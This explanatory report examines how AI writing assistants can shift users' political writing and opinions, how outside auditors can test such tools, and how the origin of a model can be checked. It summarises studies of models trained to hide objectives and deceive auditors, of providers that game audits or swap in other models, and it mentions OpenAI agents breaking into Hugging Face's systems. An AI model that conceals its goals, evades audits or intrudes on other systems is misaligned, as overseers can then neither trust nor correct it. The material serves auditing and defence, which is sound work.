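The session records fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, apparently because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. Of the critical assistant's suggestions, 18.6% were about addiction and distraction, and these subjects took up 14.5% of its users' final texts. The users wrote about half of that material in their own words.

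The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were roughly four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. This figure probably exaggerates the assistant's influence, because the assistant continued what people had already begun, so its suggestions partly followed their choice of topic. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. People with the favourable assistant wrote about noticeably different subjects from people with the critical one, and both groups covered a narrower range than people who wrote alone.

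Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. One participant disliked the assistant's praise of social media so much that they argued against it, which kept the essay on the assistant's subject. Over time, other participants began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

Jakesch, Bhat and Mor Naaman worked on all three of these studies, so the findings on co-writing depend heavily on one group of researchers. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites some support from outside this group. Dhillon and colleagues also found that suggestions can influence writers' opinions, especially when the suggestions are a paragraph long.

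### Approving text that AI has written

Autocomplete leaves most of the writing to the user, but many people now ask AI for a whole paragraph and only have to check it. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, researchers asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on three political proposals each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion.

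People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Some people may therefore have read the paragraph closely and left it unedited because they liked it, so the low editing rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Readers nevertheless got a different impression of the writers. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. These are some of the average differences on a scale from 0 to 100:

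| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

AI also made writers seem better educated, richer and more alike. Most writers disliked the idea of appearing more extreme, yet they approved text that made them appear that way. In a test with another 669 writers, pop-up warnings about such distortions did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it.

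Nothing in these results suggests that a state steered the models. The two American models and the Chinese one changed readers' impressions in much the same ways, and the proposals concerned British politics. But the study shows how much a writer's apparent views can change even when the writer has the final say. A government that wanted protest messages to sound less angry could slightly strengthen a tendency the models already have.

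The distortion is also hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help. Generating several versions and choosing the one that software predicted would be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by 55%, but people then preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%. People like the confidence that comes with exaggeration, so companies have little commercial reason to fix it.

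Readers respond to these impressions. In a game with real money, they entrusted about 1.6 pence more out of 20 to people who wrote with AI help. AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones. Both effects were larger where AI had changed the impression most. This may be partly because AI changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the most distorted paragraphs were compared with the least convincing originals.

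### Edits that move the writer's position

An assistant can also change what a text argues for. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine language models from five families, including Alibaba's Qwen, to improve social media posts on subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change while preserving their meaning. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

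Every model shifted posts in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Google's Gemma moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The researchers counted only edits that kept the writer on the same side, since people would probably reject an edit that reversed their view. The shifts are therefore changes in how strongly a post expresses the writer's view, which are easier to miss.

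When the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the system prompt, the edits shifted towards that viewpoint. As the instructions became more conservative, the edits' tendency to favour abortion weakened and even reversed. This is the most direct evidence so far that whoever controls the prompt can steer edits to a user's own political text. None of the topics concerned Chinese politics, and software rather than human readers judged the changes, so the size of the effect in a state-controlled product is unknown.

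Questioning a model does not reliably reveal how it edits. The opinions models expressed directly correlated only moderately with their edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but made users' posts less favourable to it. The question-based studies of Chinese models may therefore misjudge how those models affect drafts.

Heavy reliance on AI can also lead people to write essays that take no position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a language model raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9% compared with people who had no access to one. Models also altered the claims in existing essays when asked only to correct the grammar.

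This seems to conflict with the British finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. The difference may arise because the model in the British study always received the writer's position, or at least a rating, and tended to overstate it. Someone who gives a model only the question may get a balanced answer and leave it that way.

### Public text and private belief

Changes in wording can make the balance of opinion look different even if nobody changes their mind. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

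Suppose that 1,000 people post about a new law. Of these, 400 oppose it, 300 are neutral and 300 support it. Half of them use an assistant, which softens a quarter of the critical drafts into neutral ones and turns a quarter of the neutral drafts into supportive ones. Writers let 80% of these changes through. The share of critical posts that become neutral is then:

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10

The same share of neutral posts becomes supportive.

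| Position on the law | What people believe | What their posts say |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 400 | 360 |
| Neutral | 300 | 310 |
| In favour | 300 | 330 |

Only 70 posts have changed category, but the opponents' lead has fallen from 100 to 30. A journalist or official counting posts would conclude that the country was almost evenly divided. The 80% figure is close to the share of AI paragraphs that British writers left unedited, but it is probably too high here because people are more likely to notice a changed position than a changed tone.

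The beliefs might not stay the same for long, since people form opinions partly from what others seem to think. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a formula for how each person's opinion changes from one round of posts to the next:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λᵢ is how strongly they hold on to their original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person j's posts, and f is the change the AI makes to a post. In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, so the AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed position ν.

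For example, suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1 (m = 0.9, ν = 1). The first edited posts read as 0.55. If people give their original opinion a weight of only 0.2, opinions eventually settle where:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1), so x ≈ 0.64

A nudge of 0.05 in the wording grows into a shift of 0.14 in belief, because people react to edited posts and the AI then edits their replies. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.8, belief ends up at only 0.51, so the amplification depends heavily on how easily people influence one another. The example also assumes that everyone uses the AI for every post and that nobody learns to discount what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations on real social network data, but these are not observations of people changing their minds.

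AI can also change how readers understand a post. The researchers reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts. On abortion, the added context was more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. They traced this difference to a single guideline that X gives the model, so prompt changes like those made to Grok in 2025 might also influence how people read each other's posts.

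### From paid volunteers to a state-controlled tool

The co-writing experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing task. Williams-Ceci and colleagues don't know whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. A state-controlled assistant could influence someone every day for years, so a small effect could build up. People might also get used to its suggestions and stop reading them.

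The experimental assistants were unusually one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view, and hidden prompts kept it on that side even when the writer disagreed. A government that wanted to avoid attention would probably use a weaker slant, which would have a smaller effect on each essay. The participants also had less at stake than someone writing under their own name to a colleague or an official, so they may have accepted more suggestions, though people also do plenty of everyday writing in a hurry.

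Single-word suggestions, like those on a phone keyboard, seem to influence writers less. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories, some with word suggestions that went against gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a president. In some scenarios, these suggestions increased the number of stories that broke the stereotype. But people overrode them much more often than stereotypical ones, and stereotypical stories remained the majority in every scenario. Keyboard suggestions that contradict what a user already expects will probably have limited effect, though political opinions may be easier to change than gender stereotypes.

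These experiments tested tools that add slanted text, whereas the best-documented keyboard and search cases involve omission. Reactive writing, the tendency to write about what the tool suggests, is a reason to expect omission to matter too. It should matter most for subjects a writer would not have thought of unprompted, and less for someone who already intends to write about June Fourth.

The Bing searches for "hillary clinton-age" show that suggestions can change what people type outside the laboratory, but they don't show what anyone thought of Clinton.

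Chatbots can also persuade people to give money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. In separate tests on political issues, AI also persuaded people more than elite debaters did, but its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Much of its power therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. An assistant that answers questions at length could use this advantage, which a keyboard suggesting a few words lacks.

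The political setting may matter more than any of this. Participants in the 2023 experiment lived in the United States and those in the editing study lived in Britain. People in both countries can usually criticise the government without fear of prison. In a country with a known censor, some writers would distrust the assistant. The American warning experiment suggests that this distrust would weaken the assistant's influence on them but not remove it. Government supporters would have less reason to distrust it.

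Fear could have the opposite effect on what people write. Someone who believes that the assistant reports political errors may accept its wording immediately but privately disagree with it. Censorship would then change what people write publicly much more than what they believe, and the difference could be larger than in the American experiments.

How openly a tool interferes could also affect how well it persuades. If self-persuasion depends on feeling in control, a North Korean phone that replaces a word and displays a warning should be poor at changing minds, because the user knows who chose the word. An assistant that suggests a sentence and lets the writer decide may be better at it. None of these experiments compared the two, but the comparison would be fairly easy to run with a harmless topic and an invented censor.

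## Auditing a writing tool for political steering

An audit is a structured test of a tool by someone other than the team that built it. Citizen Lab's tests of Bing, WeChat and Apple's engraving pages were audits. An AI writing assistant is harder to audit because it can give different answers to the same request and change a text in many more ways.

### Designing the test

The auditor starts by writing matched texts that differ only in their political content. "Come to the square on Saturday to remember June Fourth" could be matched with versions about a friend's birthday and about May Fourth, the date of a 1919 student movement that the Chinese government celebrates. If an assistant alters both political dates but not the birthday, it may just be avoiding politics. If it alters only June Fourth, its changes match the government's preferences more closely.

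*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of a debate, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks the model to argue for and against each. It scores tone separately from helpfulness. The separate scoring is worth copying because an assistant could help both sides equally but make one sound less reasonable.

The auditor then runs every text in several regions and languages and on several accounts and versions of the tool, changing one of these at a time. The country where an account was registered matters because WeChat's filter still applies to mainland accounts when they are used abroad. Each test should start from a fresh installation. The texts should run in random order, because otherwise an update halfway through could affect the political texts more than the neutral ones. The auditor saves the suggestions in order,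 the full rewrites, any error messages, the time and the version number.

Before looking at the results, the auditor decides how to classify them, for example as unchanged, refused, missing a phrase, containing a replaced word or changed in meaning. At least two people should then sort the outputs without knowing which region or account each came from. The auditor then tests the differences statistically, and repeats the audit whenever the tool is updated. Repeating it a few times between updates is also useful, because suggestions can fluctuate on their own, as Bing's did.

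### How many trials an audit needs

Suppose a keyboard offers a neutral word in 50% of trials and a matched political word in 45%. The number of trials needed in each group to detect this difference is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 0.50 and 0.45, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 trials per group. Smaller differences need far more:

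| Fall in how often the word is offered | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 |
| 50% to 40% | 384 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 |

A crude filter is easy to catch, but a government could hide a small bias from anyone who runs only a few hundred tests.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Typing the same sentence 1,560 times into a keyboard that always gives the same suggestions produces only one useful observation. Suppose the auditor uses each of 156 sentences ten times, and results from the same sentence have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,560 trials then contain as much information as about 284 independent ones (1,560 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

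*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) analyzed roughly 74,000 passages that 11 models wrote on 14 political topics in 16 languages. It found that 88% of the variation in the models' positions was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and came mainly from how the prompt was worded. An auditor should therefore test a tool with many different sentences instead of repeating a few.

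Testing many words requires still more trials. With 100 words and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about five would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the 5% by 100 solves this but requires about 3,700 trials per group for each word. The political word may also be rarer than the neutral one, which could explain a gap between them. To rule this out, the auditor can check whether the gap is larger in one region than in another. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference this way takes four groups of about 3,130 trials each.

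### Omission and the missing baseline

An auditor can recognize a refusal from a single answer, but has to know what the answer should have contained to notice an omission. Amayuelas and colleagues found refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases in each language and checking the matches by hand.

Automated graders can miss this too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using OpenAI's GPT-5 as a second grader for a test of political bias. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one only looked helpful and didn't do what the user asked.

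One solution is to list the expected facts in advance. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected more than 1,500 facts relevant to 90 questions on subjects censored in China. They took the facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with a second model. They also used the second model to record whether a censored model's answers mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

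This method should work even better for rewriting and proofreading, because the user's draft provides the list of claims to check. If a draft makes 20 claims and the polished version has 18, the auditor can identify the missing two and compare what is lost from political and neutral drafts. Autocomplete has no original text to compare against, because nobody knows which words an unsteered keyboard would have suggested.

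Slant is harder to judge than omission because auditors have no agreed neutral text to compare an answer with. They could compare a tool with its foreign version, an earlier version or a competitor's product, but any of these may also be slanted.

Amayuelas and colleagues avoided the need for an outside standard by asking each model to argue for a position, argue against it and write neutrally, then measuring where the neutral passages fell between the two arguments. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%. An auditor who finds that a Chinese model takes different positions in Chinese and English may therefore have found a pattern that American and French models share. Comparing several companies' models in the same language would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the language. All the models received the same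 translated prompts, though, so the translations may have caused part of the language effect.

Their method measures consistency, so it would miss a model that slants a subject the same way in every language. They also had AI models grade pairs of arguments for even-handedness. Three graders from different developers judged the same pairs, and their pass rates ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, although they agreed on which topics were worst. An auditor can therefore be more confident about which subjects a tool treats unevenly than about how biased it is overall.

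### What different kinds of access reveal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers, which is called black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having the system prompts and logs, as a business that builds on another company's model might. White-box access includes the weights and training data, which usually only the developer has. Each of these would help an auditor find different kinds of steering:

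| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What writers actually receive, including the effects of outside filters | Rarely triggered rules, and special treatment of auditors |
| System prompts and logs | A written political instruction and when it was in use | Rules trained into the model |
| Weights | Suppressed knowledge and unusual internal reactions to a subject | System prompts and filters outside the model |
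| Training data | Deleted subjects or added censored answers | How much the data changed the model's behaviour |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three audits to measure how much access matters. The one most like an ordinary steering audit estimated the gap between a model's average results for two groups. More queries reduced the error in that estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who wants to know whether a tool treats two kinds of text differently may therefore gain more from extra queries than from access to the model's internals.

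Access matters much more if the company might cheat. In another simulation, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess. Seeing the model's internal calculations helped, probably because they are harder to fake consistently. These simulations used small classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to writing assistants.

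The third audit tested a detector for lies by four large language models. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation of lies from honest replies. The detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no internal access, and 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one internal layer. But even with full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies missing from its training data. A detector trained on lies about Tiananmen might therefore do badly on slanted descriptions of a strike.

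Other research supports combining audit methods. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used internal access to models and often found substantial bias where outside tests showed little. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that outside tests alone are unlikely to uncover some hidden behaviours, and recommends also inspecting the model's internals and auditing its training data.

### Finding hidden behaviours

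Several research groups have trained models to hide something and then measured how often auditors find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four auditing teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team without access to the model's weights and training data failed.

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and any correct guess counted as a success. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone.

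The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It made the model continue many pieces of ordinary text outside the usual chat format, where the model's training to keep the secret had less effect. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor who publicly accused a company of ten things and was right about one would soon lose credibility.

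Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall than the best methods that did not. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues got a similar result with models that hid facts such as a secret word (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). Their most effective methods included writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model finish it.

The lie-detection task was different, which may explain why those results seem to conflict with this finding. Goyal and colleagues trained their detector on labelled lies, while the AuditBench investigator had to use noisy internal data to work out what was hidden. Internal access probably helps most when the auditor already knows what to look for. The best outside methods also depend on controls that most writing apps don't give ordinary users, such as switching off the chat format or writing the beginning of the assistant's reply.

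#### Suppressed knowledge in real models

Casademunt and colleagues studied real censorship in Chinese models. Over ten answers to each question, a small Qwen model gave 26% of the expected facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The training contained none of the sensitive facts, so they must already have been in the model.

This helps an auditor tell whether a model is suppressing information or never learned it. Simple prompting methods also got much more accurate answers from DeepSeek-R1 and two other large Chinese models, but no method removed every falsehood. All these models have public weights, so the researchers didn't need the developers' permission.

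*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a suspected behaviour. The tester briefly trains the model to show the behaviour while changing only a small share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished five models with hidden behaviours from clean versions, which ten kinds of prompting attack could not do. An auditor could use it to check whether a model already tends to describe protests as threats to public order, without knowing which requests trigger the description. The researchers have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

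Another method doesn't require auditors to suspect a particular behaviour in advance. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then looked for other prompts on which the imitation failed, since these might involve behaviour the ordinary prompts hadn't covered. For political censorship in a Qwen model, the better of two versions ranked the test topics with a score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.16. This helps auditors decide what to investigate, but an unusual internal reaction doesn't show that anyone installed it deliberately.

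### Developers' own tests of even-handedness

AI companies also test their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, including requests for persuasive essays. The score is the share of pairs in which the model helped both sides about equally well:

| Model | Even-handedness |
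|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic published the test so others could repeat it, and its own models did not come first. But the test mostly covered American politics, included only single exchanges and used Claude as the main grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic ran its own models with its system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

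OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. The test measures refusals and one-sided answers, including those that omit legitimate viewpoints. OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. The test started with American English, left out answers based on web searches and used OpenAI's own model as the grader. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get perfect scores.

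OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

Results from the United States may not apply elsewhere. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models present the positions of German and Dutch parties. The German parties' average scores were between 94% and 99% under normal conditions. But when the relevant information was missing, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties.

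Both companies published their tests while the US government was pressuring them. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply with the president's order on neutral models. Companies that want government contracts have a reason to define neutrality in terms officials will accept, so a good score on a company's own test can't rule out government influence.

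None of these tests measures how an assistant changes a user's own political draft. The editing experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that a model's stated opinions only moderately predict its edits.

### What existing audit duties cover

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law has detailed rules on the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports.

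The audits check whether a developer meets the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and related matters such as cybersecurity, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A writing assistant could therefore pass an audit even if it quietly removed criticism of the governor.

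Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which come closer to covering political steering. The EU law requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether these companies meet their legal duties, including assessing and reducing risks to freedom of expression, public debate and elections. The law covers Google Search and Bing, so an auditor could examine whether names are missing from their search suggestions, but the law doesn't prescribe a test for such omissions. The audit rules generally don't cover phone keyboards, word processors or private messages.

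The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks to society. Developers do this testing themselves, though the European Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. The Act classes AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which will bring stricter checks once those rules apply. A general proofreading tool would not normally count as high-risk. Neither EU law requires regular outside audits of whether a writing assistant treats political texts equally.

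Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

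Such evaluators might see a political instruction that no outside tester could find. But METR mainly studies dangerous capabilities and whether developers can control their models, so it may never look for political instructions. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, so they could check for political steering only if OpenAI agreed to include it.

Such terms restricted an earlier investigation at OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days to investigate. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

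### When the government controls the auditor

The main objection to relying on audits is that a government that steers writing tools can also control the people who audit them. It can license only loyal firms, tell them what to test or make independent testing a crime. An official audit may even enforce the steering. For example, an honest auditor who followed China's approval standard would have to fail a model that answered too many of the questions it was supposed to refuse.

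Researchers abroad don't need that government's permission. They can download open-weight models, buy phones and test services over the internet. Citizen Lab has studied Chinese software from Toronto for years, and Kauffman found Apple's hidden list without an official role or Apple's help. Ordinary users can contribute too, as the novelist did when WPS locked her out of her draft. A government may be able to silence a few licensed auditors, but it would struggle to stop all of these people.

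Testing from abroad works less well when a tool behaves differently in its home country. Testing the domestic version may require a local phone number or a phone sold in that country, and anyone there who helps may face serious risk. Even a careful test covers only the version the auditor used, and proving that other users have the same model requires something like a digital signature.

The company may also recognise the test. Thousands of sentences about June Fourth from one new account would look suspicious, and the company could give that account unfiltered answers. Auditors can spread the trials over many accounts and mix them with ordinary writing, but this makes a test with 1,560 trials per group much slower. They should also keep some test sentences secret, because a company could correct its answers to the published sentences and leave the rest of the filter in place.

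Foreign auditors may also be biased toward their own governments, and the US standards agency's tests of Chinese models could not have detected an American slant. It would help if groups in several countries ran the same tests, included subjects sensitive to their own governments, and published the raw outputs. Anyone could then regrade the answers, so a biased grader would matter less.

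## Proving which model is running and where it came from

To apply an audit's results to their own writing tool, people need to know who made the tool's model and whether the copy that is running is the published one. They can establish both from model provenance, a checkable record of who made a model, what went into it and how it was later changed. Tools that identify who wrote a particular text serve a different purpose and can put writers in danger.

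Each technique for establishing provenance proves something fairly narrow:

| Technique | What goes in | What someone checks | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The model's files and the publisher's secret key | Whether the files match the signature | The key's holder approved exactly these files |
| Component list | The developer's account of the base model, training data and software | Whether the list is complete and fits other evidence | What the developer claims |
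| Public log | A fingerprint of every released version | Whether a version is on the list and old entries are intact | Everyone can see the same releases |
| Hardware attestation | The software a server loads and a secret key inside its chip | The chip's signature and the published fingerprint | Which software the server loaded |
| Derivation test | The answers or weights of two models, plus unrelated ones | Whether the two are more alike than chance allows | The models are probably related |

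### Signatures, component lists and logs

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of its files and combines it with a secret key. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that WeChat uses to recognise images. Anyone with the matching public key can check the files. Changing even one of the model's billions of numbers produces a completely different hash, so the check fails. But anyone who steals the secret key can still sign anything, and so can a publisher acting on a government's orders.

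A model's signature doesn't show which earlier model it was built from. If a company fine-tunes a signed model, the new files have a hash that doesn't resemble the old one. The company therefore has to name the original in a component list, or AI bill of materials. It can sign the list too, but that signature only proves who made the claims.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, lets developers name the base model they used but doesn't require or verify this. It cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent model.

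A public log makes it harder to give one person a special version in secret. The publisher adds the hash of each release to the log, then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved the original would notice. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the publisher needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

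Apple uses a log like this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software of every production build and list it in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log". Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that staff have no way around the privacy protections, even during an outage, and that attackers be unable to single out particular users' data. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

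These are privacy protections, and they wouldn't prevent political steering. Apple could list a build that contained a word filter, and every device would accept it. Researchers could at least look for the filter in the published software, which they can't do with WeChat's servers. The log also can't cover requests that the phone passes to another company, as Apple's Chinese version does with some requests to Alibaba.

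Knowing which software a server runs doesn't tell users who trained the model. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple's new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini. Users need a list of a system's components to learn where its model came from.

### Checking a model on someone else's server

A server can use hardware attestation to prove what software it is running. The user's device sends the server a random number, which prevents it from reusing an old answer. A chip in the server computes a hash of the software as it loads, then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.

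The measurement has to include the system prompt and any filters as well as the weights. Otherwise a provider could run an approved model behind a political filter and still pass the check. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in a country whose government they distrust.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this approach promising, but it works only if providers adopt it. Otherwise, outsiders mostly have to judge a hosted model by its answers. In earlier research, software could tell different models apart by their style about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried to tell models from compressed versions of the same models, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is unreliable too, because a system prompt can make it give a false one. A dishonest provider could also recognise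 well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Many stronger checks require internal data that hosted services don't provide, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

Some sellers appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 access points run by unofficial resellers. Eleven failed an identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. The likely motive is saving money, but a writer who chose an American model to avoid Chinese political rules could have been subject to them anyway. The check used LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers and sometimes gets them wrong, so a single result doesn't prove which model was running.

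### Testing whether one model derives from another

If a developer hides a model's origin, outsiders can compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models the same random fragments of text. They record how often each of the other models predicts the same next word as the suspect. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

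Suppose that, over 1,000 fragments, a suspect agrees with its possible parent 52% of the time and with the closest unrelated model 41% of the time. A standard test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/T) = 0.11 / 0.0223 ≈ 4.9

Here μ and μ₁ are the two rates of agreement, p is their average (0.465) and T is the number of fragments. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. But this only rules out luck in the choice of fragments, and two unrelated models trained on similar text may also agree unusually often. Nikolić and colleagues found that using more fragments caught more derived models but produced more false accusations. The choice of unrelated models matters too. With only four of them, fewer than 10% of the accusations in the more varied of two collections were correct.

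*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models have the same ancestry by looking for mistakes they share. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't. A suspect model that repeats most of these mistakes probably has the same ancestry as the source.

When the weights are public, researchers can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually leaves each of a model's internal units in its original place, so unit 500 in a derived model still looks most like unit 500 in its parent. Two independently trained models show no such pattern, because training starts from random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this to detect models derived from Llama 2, including one whose further training amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's own. A developer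 could hide the link by shuffling the units, so the paper also includes a version of the test that realigns them first.

The *modelDNA* tool compares small samples of the weights. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical 15 GB model, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

| Test | What it needs from the suspect | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Over 600 models | 90–95% of accusations correct, 80–90% of derived models found |
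| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 770 pairs | 87.8% of related pairs found, with false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs |
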